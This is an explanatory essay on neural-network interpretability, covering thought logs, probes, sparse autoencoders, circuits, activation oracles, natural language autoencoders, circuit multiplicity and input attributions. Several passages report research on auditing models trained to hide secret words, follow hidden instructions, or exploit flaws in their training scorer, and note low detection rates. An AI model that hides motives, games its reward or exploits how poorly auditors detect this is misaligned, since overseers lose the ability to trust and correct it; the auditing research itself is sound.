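Ramsey and colleagues argue that a network's counterpart of a lasting belief would have to be in its weights, because activations last only while the network processes an input. A person, by contrast, can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials. They saw no way to separate one proposition from another in the weights. Later experiments suggest that partial separation is possible. Chalmers describes how researchers edited one layer of the language model GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when the prompt was "Rome has a tower called ...", it did not answer "the Eiffel Tower", although a person with the new belief probably would. Propositional modularity in language models therefore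 looks like a matter of degree.

### Who sued whom?

Two years earlier, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn had argued against network models of the mind from the opposite side. They assumed that beliefs exist and accepted that a network's states can represent things, but they objected that these states lack the internal structure of sentences.

In a conventional computer, the expression "A and B" contains "A" as a part, so a single rule that takes any "X and Y" and returns "X" works for every pair of statements. In a network with one unit for "A and B" and another for "A", the first unit does not contain the second, and training has to establish the link between them from examples. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that human thought needs expressions that contain their parts, because people can understand an unlimited number of new sentences, and anyone who can think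 that the bank sued the customer can also think that the customer sued the bank. They concluded that the mind is not a network at the level of thought, although a network might serve as the hardware for a symbol system.

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky replied that they had overlooked what distributed representations can do. His method gives one vector (a list of numbers) to each thing and another to each role, and multiplies them. Suppose the vectors are:

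- Bank: (1, 2)
- Customer: (3, 1)
- The party that sues: (0.6, 0.8)
- The party sued: (0.8, −0.6)

Multiplying each number for the bank by each number for "the party that sues" gives (0.6, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6). Doing the same for the customer and "the party sued" gives (2.4, −1.8, 0.8, −0.6). The sum, (3, −1, 2, 1), represents "the bank sued the customer". Swapping the roles gives (2.6, 1.8, 2.2, −0.4), which represents "the customer sued the bank".

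Every number in (3, −1, 2, 1) depends on both parties, but we can still recover who sued. We multiply the two numbers in each half by the numbers for the suing role, 0.6 and 0.8, and add the results: 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1, and 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. This gives (1, 2), which represents the bank.

The dispute went on for years, and Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, was still arguing that Smolensky's solution fails. The usual objection is that the bank is not part of (3, −1, 2, 1) the way a word is part of a sentence, and that something absent cannot cause anything. This may matter for theories of the human mind, but someone trying to read a network only needs to be able to recover the structure and change the output by changing it.

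There is some evidence that trained language models develop their own binding method. Chalmers reports an experiment in which probes identified names and countries in a model's activations and then matched them, producing propositions such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy). The vectors for Greg and Italy shared a value in a particular part of the activation space.

### What the evidence for propositional content shows

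The best-known evidence comes from a network trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without the rules or a picture of the board. Researchers then trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the network's activations. Goldstein and Levinstein report that the probes had an error rate of only 1.7%, or about one wrong square per position. Chalmers describes a further test in which researchers altered the activations so that a square read as white instead of black, and the network's moves changed to suit a white piece there.

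The experiment shows that a network can carry information that is true or false of a situation, such as the proposition "There is a black piece on e4", and that this information affects what the network does. From this and similar studies, Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have robust internal representations. They are more cautious about beliefs and desires, because most theories say these also require stable dispositions to act, and they find the data on those dispositions inconclusive.

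Othello is also an unusually favourable case for probing, because the researchers knew the true state of the board at every move and could use it to train and check the probes. Nobody has comparable data for checking what a language model represents about a customer's honesty. The researchers also had to decide in advance which propositions to look for, so their probes for the pieces on the board could not reveal anything they had not thought of.

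Failing to find a feature in a network is weak evidence that it is absent, because the probe may be of the wrong kind. In the single-unit example above, the best linear probe (one that uses only a weighted sum and a constant) explains just half of the variation in each feature, however rare the features are, while a ReLU recovers them almost perfectly.

A successful probe identifies what an internal state represents, but not whether the state is a belief or some other attitude, such as a supposition. A direction that tracks non-refundable fees might also be active when the customer suspects that a fee is non-refundable, or when the chatbot is working through a hypothetical case. An engineer would have to rule out these possibilities before calling the state a belief.

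### Chalmers's thought log

Chalmers wants researchers to identify both the content and the attitude, and calls this propositional interpretability. Finding which concepts are active is not enough, because "kill" and "humans" are active in both "kill humans" and "don't kill humans". His long-term goal is a thought log, a running record of a system's most important attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgment with credence 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move.

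A complete log of a system's attitudes would be infinite. Anyone who believes that Paris is in France is also disposed to accept that "Paris is in France or the moon is made of cheese", and the second claim could be replaced with any other. Chalmers therefore suggests restricting the log, for example to occurrent attitudes (those active at the moment), leaving out dispositional ones such as standing beliefs. He also uses a deliberately minimal notion of an attitude, on which even a thermostat has a goal, so that researchers can pursue the project without first settling whether AI systems have minds.

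He uses two principles from the philosophy of mind to decide what a state is about. The first is based on information, or what the state correlates with, and the second on use, or how the state affects later processing and behaviour. The Othello evidence is persuasive because it satisfies both.

In January 2025, Chalmers wrote that no existing method came close to a full log, and he expected the work to take decades. The technique behind the Eiffel Tower edit handles one fact at a time. Probes need a list of propositions with known answers, and it is unclear how to build one for goals. Sparse autoencoders are more promising for an open-ended log because they can turn up things nobody asked about, but they mostly find concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, rather than whole propositions. Even these concepts need careful interpretation, since a "sycophancy" feature may be active because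 the model is flattering someone, without the model representing sycophancy at all. A chain of thought is already in sentences, but it is often unfaithful and leaves things out. Newer tools put activations directly into words, with mixed results so far. Barez and colleagues cite a test in which such tools gave no advantage over reading the transcript for predicting a model's behaviour.

### Could two different logs both be right?

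Suppose an AI agent that handles loans refuses a minority applicant. A log could explain the refusal by recording a judgment that she will default and a goal of avoiding losses, or equally by recording a judgment that she will repay and a goal of excluding the minority. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, applies an argument by the philosophers W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson to thought logging. They argued that several incompatible sets of attitudes may fit all the evidence equally well. If so, the log would partly record the interpreter's own choices.

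In this example, more evidence would help. The engineer could run the agent on the same application with a guarantee that covers any loss. An agent that only wanted to avoid losses should now approve the loan, while one that wanted to exclude the minority should still refuse it. She could also examine the network's internals. Davidson's interpreter could use only behaviour, but Chalmers allows all the computational facts. If a direction in the network tracks default across thousands of applicants, a low value for this applicant would be useful evidence.

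But the abstract also applies the argument to internal organisation, and looking inside doesn't always resolve the ambiguity. If human loan officers refused nearly everyone who later seemed likely to default, a direction that tracks "will default" also tracks "a loan officer would refuse". The engineer can tell the two apart only from cases where they differ, and the records may contain very few. We face similar ambiguity with other people and resolve it by assuming that they are broadly like us. Chalmers warns that this assumption may fail for AI systems.

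The objection does not rule out thought logging, but it should change how people use a log. An entry such as "judges that the applicant will default" is weak evidence unless it comes with the other interpretations that someone tested and rejected.

### What a log leaves out

A log of dispositional beliefs can also be the same for two networks that work differently. Suppose two chatbots both answer yes when asked whether account 12 is overdrawn or closed, so the log has the same entry for both. The first chatbot has that exact answer stored in its weights from training. The second has only the fact that the account is overdrawn, and works out the answer using a general method for handling "or".

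The customer pays money into account 12, so an engineer edits the fact that the account is overdrawn. The second chatbot starts to answer no, while the first still answers yes. To predict the effect of the edit, the engineer needed to know how the two mechanisms differed, and the log did not show this.

A log of occurrent attitudes handles this case better, since "account 12 is overdrawn" would appear as an intermediate step in the second chatbot's log but not in the first's. Chalmers also suggests recording which attitudes led to which others, and which internal mechanisms produced them. These additions would answer the objection, but someone would have to work out the mechanism first, and the log was attractive partly because people could expect to follow it without doing that. For an engineer predicting what the chatbot will say after the next change to its records, the entries about mechanism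 may be the most useful part of the log.

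## How much can interpretability tools read, and would two analysts agree?

Recording which mechanism produced an answer requires tools for finding mechanisms. Depending on the tool, interpretability researchers get a score, a list of features, a diagram of connections, or a paragraph of English. Only the paragraph is already made of statements, and many of those are false. An auditor who relies on one of these tools needs to know how often it is right and whether a second analyst, using the same tool on the same network, would reach the same statement.

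### Probes

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether the bank chatbot's activations carry the information that a fee is non-refundable. She collects 1,000 conversations, half of them about non-refundable fees, and records the activations h at one layer. She then fits a list of weights w and a constant b so that

score = w · h + b

is high for the non-refundable fees and low for the others. (The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results.) Finally, she tests the probe on conversations that she didn't use for the fitting. The output is one number per conversation, and it means "non-refundable" only because she supplied the labels.

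An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. If the small credit network had an extra unit that copied the applicant's age, with an outgoing weight of zero, a probe could read age from the activations without error, even though the unit would not affect any applicant's score. The usual check is to change the activations along w and see whether the output changes, as in the Othello study.

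### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It learns its own list of features, often many thousands of them, by rewriting each activation as a sum of a few. It computes

f = ReLU(Ah + a)

ĥ = Df + d

where f holds the strength of each feature, ĥ is the rebuilt activation, and each column of D is one feature's direction. Training adjusts A, a, D and d to reduce

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + ...).

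The first part is the squared error of the rebuilt activation. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. The analyst chooses the penalty's weight, λ.

The layer that stored three features in two dimensions shows what the penalty does. An applicant with a missed payment and high debt had the stored numbers (0.5, 0.87). With λ = 0.1, three possible ways of rewriting them compare as follows:

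| Features and strengths | Squared error | Total strength | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment 1, high debt 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Missed payment 2, high debt 2, change of address 1 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |
| One merged feature, "missed payment and high debt", 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

The penalty correctly rules out the second row, which includes a change of address that never happened. But if the list has room for a fourth feature, the merged feature incurs a lower penalty than the two true ones. An analyst who chose a longer list could therefore report one feature where her colleague reports two, even though both autoencoders would rebuild these activations perfectly.

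The features come without names, so a person or a language model reads the texts in which a feature is strongest and writes a one-sentence label. The usual test of a label is whether another language model can use it to predict the feature's strength in new texts. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* points out that a low score can mean either a meaningless feature or just a bad label, and that researchers have only a weak consensus on which benchmarks to use.

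### Circuits and attribution graphs

Circuit discovery looks for the connections that carry out a particular behaviour. The analyst picks prompts that show the behaviour, such as "When Ana and Ben went to the shop, Ana gave the bag to", which should continue with "Ben", and prepares altered versions, for example with other names. For each connection in the network, she replaces the normal signal with the one from an altered prompt and measures how much less the network favours the correct answer. Connections whose effect exceeds a threshold form the circuit. Because a network has so many connections, most methods don't test each one but estimate its effect from how sensitive the output is to small changes in its signal. The output is a diagram of, say, 200 connections, and someone still has to work out what each part does.

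An attribution graph is a similar diagram for a single answer, with features as its nodes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) used one to examine a reply from Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by the researchers' employer, Anthropic. A user had asked the model to work out a sum with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and did not mention the conflict. In the graph, an "ends in 91" feature from before the tool call affected the answer more than an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's output. The model had apparently worked out the sum while reading the question and then relied more on its own result than on the tool's.

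This is close to the explanation people ask for, because it makes a causal claim in ordinary words. But it is an estimate about one reply, and the labels "ends in 91" and "ends in 92" are an analyst's interpretation.

### Asking another model

Researchers have also tried training a language model to put activations into words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, use two copies of a model: the target, which they want to investigate, and the oracle, which answers questions about it. They run the target on a text and record its activations. The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder for each recorded activation, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At an early layer, they add the recorded activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder:

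new h = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

The bars stand for the length of a vector, so the added vector is always as long as the one already there. The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers. Some contain questions about the target's instructions or a property of the text. In others, the oracle has to guess the words just before or after the recorded ones.

In the hardest tests, the oracle had to uncover a model's secret. Each of 20 models had learned to hint at a secret word without ever using it. A single question to the oracle revealed the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. For models that followed a hidden instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%. But on one of the three kinds of secret tested, a method that used no activations did better than the oracle.

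Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracle is often wrong and will answer even when its confidence is low, because they did not train it to express uncertainty. It also reveals nothing about the mechanism. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that, in a test of released oracles, about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

### From activation to text and back

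A question can also give away its own answer. An oracle that is asked whether a model took the user for a Russian speaker may say yes because the question suggests it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid this with a natural language autoencoder, which involves no question. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a text z. Another copy, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces the average of

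‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's attempt. The researchers report success as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 if it is perfect. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This formula does not require the text to be true, or even readable. The researchers therefore start by training both copies on summaries written by another Claude model. They asked that model to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a passage.

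The best result came from a real fault in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The autoencoder's texts mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and even before the user's message contained any obvious hint. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

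The researchers also tested whether editing the autoencoder's text could change Claude's behaviour. Claude was writing a couplet that it normally ended with "rabbit". They replaced the rabbit references in the text with references to a mouse, had the reconstructor convert both versions to activations, and added the difference to Claude's activations. Claude then stopped using "rabbit" as the rhyme and usually chose "mouse" or "house", although this worked cleanly only about half the time.

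In a more realistic test, an automated auditor investigated a model that Anthropic had secretly trained to exploit known flaws in the software that scores models during training. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the auditor had no access to the training data and found this motive 12% to 15% of the time with the new tool, compared with less than 3% with other tools. The improvement is clear, but an auditor that misses the motive in at least 85% of attempts can't certify that a model has no hidden motive.

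### True enough to identify, too false to quote

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) took explanations generated by four autoencoders that Anthropic had released, split them into single claims, and checked each claim against the passage the model had been reading. The passage contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the claims. In one case, the passage gave a performer's real name, but the explanation gave three different names, all invented.

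Even so, another language model given only these texts could identify each passage's true continuation among ten candidates at least 96% of the time. When Lek and colleagues trained their own autoencoders, errors became more common as reconstruction improved.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, give a good account of how both can be true. The reconstructor needs a text that picks out the right activation, and a text can do this without describing the activation correctly, much as a passport number identifies a person without describing her. Consistent with this account, the earlier *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that one decoder's texts picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, while simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

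These error rates apply to claims about the passage, which anyone can check. There is no strong reason to expect claims about what the model was planning or suspecting to be more accurate, and nobody can check those directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise trusting general themes over details, giving more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring words, and confirming anything important by another method. They followed this advice in the rigged-tool case, where the autoencoder suggested the explanation and the attribution graph supported it. Their tool also writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so running it on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical.

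Bazzani and Mossing (2026) improved on earlier versions in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They gave the verbaliser activations from many layers at once and briefly rewarded it for true claims at the end of training, which made its claims more accurate without much loss elsewhere. When they rewarded true claims throughout training, the texts became vague. They also tested whether readers could tell from the texts that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, which is the kind of causal question an auditor would ask. Neither their improvements nor longer training helped with this.

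### Near-perfect activations, missed emergencies

Even a correct reading may not help anyone fix the model. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 400 descriptions of patients, 144 of which involved a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B pointed out 65 of the hazards, or 45%. The best linear probe trained on its activations scored a randomly chosen hazardous case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 98.2% of the time.

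Basu and colleagues subtract one percentage from the other to get a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does. This overstates the gap because the percentages measure different things, ranking pairs of cases correctly and catching hazards, and because the program that graded the replies missed some warnings, such as advice to contact the patient's healthcare provider. A better grading program counted 73% of hazards as caught. The data also made the probe's task easier. Doctors wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages, so a probe that only recognised the doctors' cases would score about 83%.

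There is probably still a gap, though, and the attempts to close it went badly. The researchers changed the activations in four ways while the model was answering. The table gives a leading result for each method. The first row is for a different model, Steerling-8B, which routes its computation through thousands of named medical concepts.

| What they changed | Missed hazards now caught | Correct warnings lost |
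|---|---|---|
| Named medical concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activations at one layer, moved towards those of caught hazards | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| The same approach at the layer with the best probe, with a stronger push | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Changing the named concepts worked no better than changing random ones. The sparse autoencoder had 3,695 features that were associated with hazards, but setting the top 20 to the levels typical of caught hazards did not change any decisions. Basu and colleagues suspect that later layers compensated for the change. Their autoencoder may also have been poor, since it used 1,455 features for an average token, and a sparse autoencoder is meant to use only a few. But even the best method left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected.

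The result is worse for engineers who want to repair a model from the inside than for those who only want to monitor it. Basu and colleagues suggest that a hospital could run the probe as a separate alarm and send flagged cases to a nurse. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) note a similar pattern in one benchmark, where ordinary prompting and further training often controlled a model better than interpretability methods did. They also argue that the output of circuit discovery, such as a finding that two layers interact, is not specific or legible enough to help a developer find a fault.

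### Two credit networks with the same scores

Suppose a tool did give a complete and accurate description of a network. Two analysts could still disagree about what the network does. The small credit network computed h = ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) and gave a score of 1 − h. A second lender's network has one hidden unit,

g = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1),

and its output also receives the two inputs directly, so that the score is x1 + x2 − g.

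| Missed payment (x1) | High debt (x2) | h in the first network | g in the second network | Score in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The scores also match for all other non-negative inputs, such as x1 = 0.3 and x2 = 0.4. Both networks output x1 + x2 if that sum is at most 1, and 1 otherwise.

But the hidden unit in the first network is active when neither mark is present, while the one in the second is active when both are. An engineer would describe the first network as checking for a clean record, and the second as counting the marks and subtracting one if there are two. No test of inputs and outputs could tell the networks apart, but someone with white-box access could do so by forcing the hidden unit to zero. The first network would then refuse everybody, while the second would give scores of 0, 1, 1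 and 2 and make the same four decisions as before.

Even with white-box access, two analysts could disagree about which parts of the second network form its circuit. One could present the two direct connections and the other the whole network, because the network makes all the same decisions without its hidden unit.

### 45,543 explanations of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the field's standards pick out a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, and 85 reproduced its behaviour perfectly. They then interpreted the units in each circuit as logic gates such as AND and OR, and found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit that fit its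 activations. Most of the 45,543 interpretations contradict each other.

The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two different algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network that behaved like the steps of each, even when they changed the values inside it. Both algorithms fit perfectly, in 159 places altogether, so this method did not identify a single explanation either. In further experiments with other small networks, every network had more than one circuit interpretation. Networks with larger hidden layers had more explanations, while those that had learned several tasks at once had fewer. A large language model is much bigger and also does far more things, so it is hard to guess how many explanations it would have.

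Whether it matters that an explanation isn't unique depends on its use. Méloux and colleagues mention the view that an explanation only has to predict and control behaviour. They compare this to physics, where Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics start from different quantities but make identical predictions. Prediction and control may be enough for an engineer, but contradictory accounts of the lender's factors would be a problem for a refusal notice. If all 45,543 explanations showed that the missed payment counted, though, a court would not care how else they differed. The important question is how often the differences affect the statement that someone files or sends.

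### 15,840 analyses of one behaviour

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured this in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers and, by Mahale's count, 32,491 connections. The behaviour studied was completing sentences like the one about Ana and Ben. Mahale identified seven choices an analyst must make, including how to switch off a connection, how to measure the damage and how large an effect must be to count. Mahale took every option for these choices from a published implementation and fixed the analysis plan before the main run.

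The plan had 18,480 combinations of options. One of the seven discovery methods crashed every time because of an error in the software library, leaving 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of these, no connection passed the threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, and a fixed program turned each circuit into a statement of the kind a provider might file under Annex IV of the EU's AI Act, which lists the required technical documentation. The statement gives whether early, middle or late layers dominate the circuit and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed.

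Mahale then calculated how often two analyses gave different statements. This figure can be high even when a majority agrees. If six of ten analysts say "early" and four say "late", 24 of the 45 possible pairs (53%) disagree.

| Comparison | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| All 7,561 analyses | 73.2% |
| Only analyses with the same measure of damage | 59.4% |
| Only circuits of the same size, with statements that mention layers but not size | 27.1% |

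The most common conclusion, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of the analyses, and the second most common, "late layers, sparse", came from 28.5%. A regulator who received both would have two contradictory accounts of the same model doing the same task. Using the same measure of damage in every analysis increased agreement more than standardizing any other single choice, and the random seed made almost no difference.

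The evidence suggests that the circuits are not the same mechanism found in different places. The median pair shared only 4% of their connections, and the agreement between which examples each circuit got right was close to chance (0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

But when Mahale compared circuits of equal size, using statements that included the size class, discovered circuits disagreed in 27.5% of pairs and random ones in 42.3%, so the discovered circuits were not just noise. Disagreement depended on size. Discovered circuits with ten connections disagreed in 45% of pairs, while those with 5,000 or more always gave the same statement. Random circuits with 5,000 or more connections also always gave the same statement, because they touch every component of the network, so agreement at that size doesn't show whether the statement is informative.

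### When is a statement stable enough to file?

Mahale proposes a rule for filing such evidence. The provider lists every combination of choices that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each option, and publishes the program that turns circuits into statements. It then runs all the combinations and finds π*, the share that gives the most common statement. The statement is fit to file at a tolerance of α if

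π* ≥ 1 − α.

With a tolerance of 20%, at least 80% of the analyses have to agree. The study's 41.1% is far too low. Even the vaguest statement Mahale tried, with only two possible versions, reached just 72.9%.

A regulator can apply the rule without deciding which analyst is right, and it would stop a provider from running many analyses and filing the one it likes best. But the rule checks only whether analyses agree, not whether they are correct, and large random circuits would pass it easily. The provider also draws up the list of defensible choices, so it could pass by keeping the list short. A regulator who adopted the rule would have to set the list itself or let critics add to it, and separately test whether the circuit does better than a random one.

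All of these numbers come from one small model and one task. Mahale plans to repeat the study on a second model, Pythia-160m, and says the effect of scale is hard to predict. Mahale's calculation also gives every combination equal weight, whereas real analysts might mostly use the same few defaults and agree more often. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) also found that small changes in the data or settings led to vastly different circuits, partly because a component's effect varies so much from one input to the next. They want researchers to report stability routinely.

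Other researchers are trying to make circuits more stable. *CIRCUS* (2026) runs the analysis under many settings and keeps the connections that recur, but so far only on short factual prompts and models with one to two billion weights. *Certified Circuits* (2026) looks for circuits that are guaranteed to stay the same when the examples change within set limits. Either approach would make two analysts more likely to produce the same diagram, though they could still interpret it differently.

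### Two verbalisers for the same model

Tools that describe a model's internals in plain English can still disagree. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, trained two autoencoders on the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The first started from Claude's guesses about what a model would be thinking, and the second from statements that Claude was told to make false. After training, the two were almost equally good at reconstruction, explaining 70% and 68% of the variance. But another Claude model, judging their claims against the passages, rated 7.6% of the first autoencoder's claims plausible and only 0.7% of the second's.

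Some differences between analysts disappear in training. When Zhang and Turner added a sentence about destroying Carthage to all of Claude's guesses, the autoencoder soon stopped producing it, because it took up space and did not help the reconstructor. False claims can survive if they vary with the passage in a way the reconstructor can use, or if a few correct words supply most of the information used for reconstruction. For a passage about exercise that broke off at "exer", both autoencoders quoted the fragment correctly, but the first described the passage as marketing for rehabilitation equipment and the second described it as about a book.

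Larger models do better, at least on broad themes. For Anthropic's autoencoder on Claude Opus 4.6, Zhang and Turner cite plausibility rates of 64% for claims about a passage's theme and 24% for claims about details, even though it explained less of the variance (61%) than either of their own autoencoders. An auditor who chose among the three by reconstruction score would pick one of the two small ones. Of those two, the one that had learned from false statements scored only two percentage points lower.

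## Do input attributions and counterfactuals show why a decision was made?

Lenders and employers can avoid naming hidden units by explaining a model's decisions in terms of its input variables, which already have names. A separate program queries the finished model and produces a post-hoc explanation. This may be an attribution, which scores how much each input variable contributed to the output, or a counterfactual explanation, which describes how the input would have had to differ for the decision to change. Both depend only on the scores the model gives to various inputs, so two analysts who disagree about a network's circuits can still agree on its attributions if they use the same method and settings.

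The small credit network is a good test case because we know exactly what it computes. It gives a score of 1 to an applicant who has missed a payment, has high debt, or both, and 0 to anyone else. The methods give different results for an applicant who has both missed a payment and has high debt.

### Gradients and LIME

The gradient of a score is a list of slopes, one for each input variable. A slope is the rate at which the score changes when that variable changes slightly. For the applicant with both marks, the sum inside the hidden unit is −1, which ReLU turns into zero. A slight change to either input leaves the sum negative and the unit at zero, so both slopes are zero. When the input is an image, each pixel has a slope, and engineers often display the slopes as a heat map called a saliency map.

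LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) covers a wider neighbourhood. It makes altered copies of the applicant's file, runs them through the model, and fits a simple weighted sum of the inputs to the resulting scores. Copies closer to the original count for more in the fit. The coefficients of the weighted sum are the attribution.

With only four possible files, we can calculate the coefficients by hand. Suppose the applicant's own file has weight 1, each file with one mark removed has weight w, and the clean file has weight w². The best-fitting coefficient for each mark is then w/(1 + w), which is 0.5 if w is 1 but about 0.09 if w is 0.1. The result depends on which files the analyst counts as close, and the network doesn't determine that choice.

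### Shapley values

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a formula from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. The score for input variable j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |J|! (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(J ∪ {j}) − v(J) ]

where d is the number of input variables and the sum runs over every set J of variables that leaves out j. The term v(J) is the model's score when the variables in J have the applicant's values and the others have values from some reference, such as a clean file. In other words, the program starts from the reference, switches in the applicant's values one at a time, and notes how much the score changes at each step. It then averages these changes over every possible order.

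The applicant with both marks has only two orders:

| Order | Missed payment adds | High debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment first | 1 | 0 |
| High debt first | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two halves add up to 1, which is the gap between her score and the clean file's. The inputs of a 30-input model can form about a billion sets, so programs often use a sample of them.

The attributions depend heavily on the reference. If we compare her with someone who has missed a payment but has little debt, the score is already 1 before we switch in any of her values, so both marks get an attribution of zero. Analysts often avoid picking a single reference by filling in missing values from a sample of past applicants, but they still have to choose which past applicants to use.

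Suppose a lender's score is 1 for everyone from Northside and 0 for everyone else, and the file also records ethnicity, which the model ignores. As before, 80% of minority applicants and 20% of majority applicants live in Northside, and the groups are the same size. A minority applicant from Northside gets these attributions:

| Source of the missing values | Postcode | Ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.5 | 0 |
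| Only applicants who match her on the known variables | 0.35 | 0.15 |

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two approaches agree only when the input variables are independent. The first row reflects what the model uses, and the second also reflects what ethnicity predicts about postcode. An auditor who found 0.15 for ethnicity in a report would need to know which approach the lender used before concluding anything about discrimination.

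### Counterfactual search

A counterfactual search looks for the smallest change that would reverse the decision. If x is the applicant's file and v is the change, the program tries to

minimise ‖v‖ so that x + v gets a different decision from x.

For the applicant with both marks, only the clean file leads to approval, so both marks have to change.

Someone has to define the size of a change, such as how many months in a job are equivalent to €1,000 of income. They must also specify which values are possible. If the program treated the two marks as ordinary numbers, it would recommend 0.25 for each, which gives a score of exactly 0.5 but would require a quarter of a missed payment.

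Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that if the program has found the closest alternative, the applicant knows that no smaller change would have worked. But practical programs search by rules of thumb that do not guarantee this, so she learns only that one particular file would have succeeded.

### Two fires

These results are compatible because they concern different questions. The table also includes an applicant who has missed a payment and lives in Northside. The postcode network from the earlier example refuses this applicant.

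| Question | Both marks, credit network | Missed payment and Northside, postcode network |
|---|---|---|
| Would changing one of the two inputs reverse the decision? | No | Yes, either one |
| How fast does the score change with each input? (gradient) | 0 | 1 |
| How much of the gap to a file with neither is due to each input? (Shapley) | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |
| What is the smallest change that leads to approval? (counterfactual) | Both inputs | Either input |

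A version of the problem in the first column also arises in law. Under the "but for" test, an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without the act. Suppose two people each light a fire, and the fires merge and burn down a house that either fire alone would have destroyed. The house would still have burned without the first fire or without the second, so by this test neither person caused the damage. Courts usually avoid that result by treating both fires as causes. Some legal theorists defend this with another test, under which an act is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm.

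A missed payment and high debt are like the two fires because either alone is enough for a refusal. Each therefore passes the theorists' test. Neither passes the "but for" test when checked separately, although the pair does. A refusal notice that has to give the principal reasons could truthfully list both, but an applicant who reads it may well assume, wrongly, that paying off her debt would improve her chances.

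The Shapley values do not help her with this. They are 0.5 and 0.5 in both columns, although one applicant has to change two things and the other only one, so she can't use them to tell the two cases apart. For someone deciding what to do next, the counterfactual is the better explanation.

### Saliency maps of untrained networks

An attribution can also fail because it hardly depends on the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one experiment, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back layer by layer. In another, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it reproduced the shuffled labels with over 95% accuracy. A saliency map that explains what a network has learned should look very different in both experiments from the map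 for the original network.

Plain gradient maps changed substantially when the network's weights were randomised, but maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant that drops negative slopes at each ReLU, stayed the same even when all the weights were random. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture and needs no training. A neat outline of a bird therefore does not show that the network recognised the bird by its shape, because a network that has learned nothing produces almost the same picture.

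Integrated Gradients adds up the slopes along a straight line from a reference to the input. The bird was still visible in its maps after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the pattern of positive and negative scores had lost all resemblance to the original almost at once.

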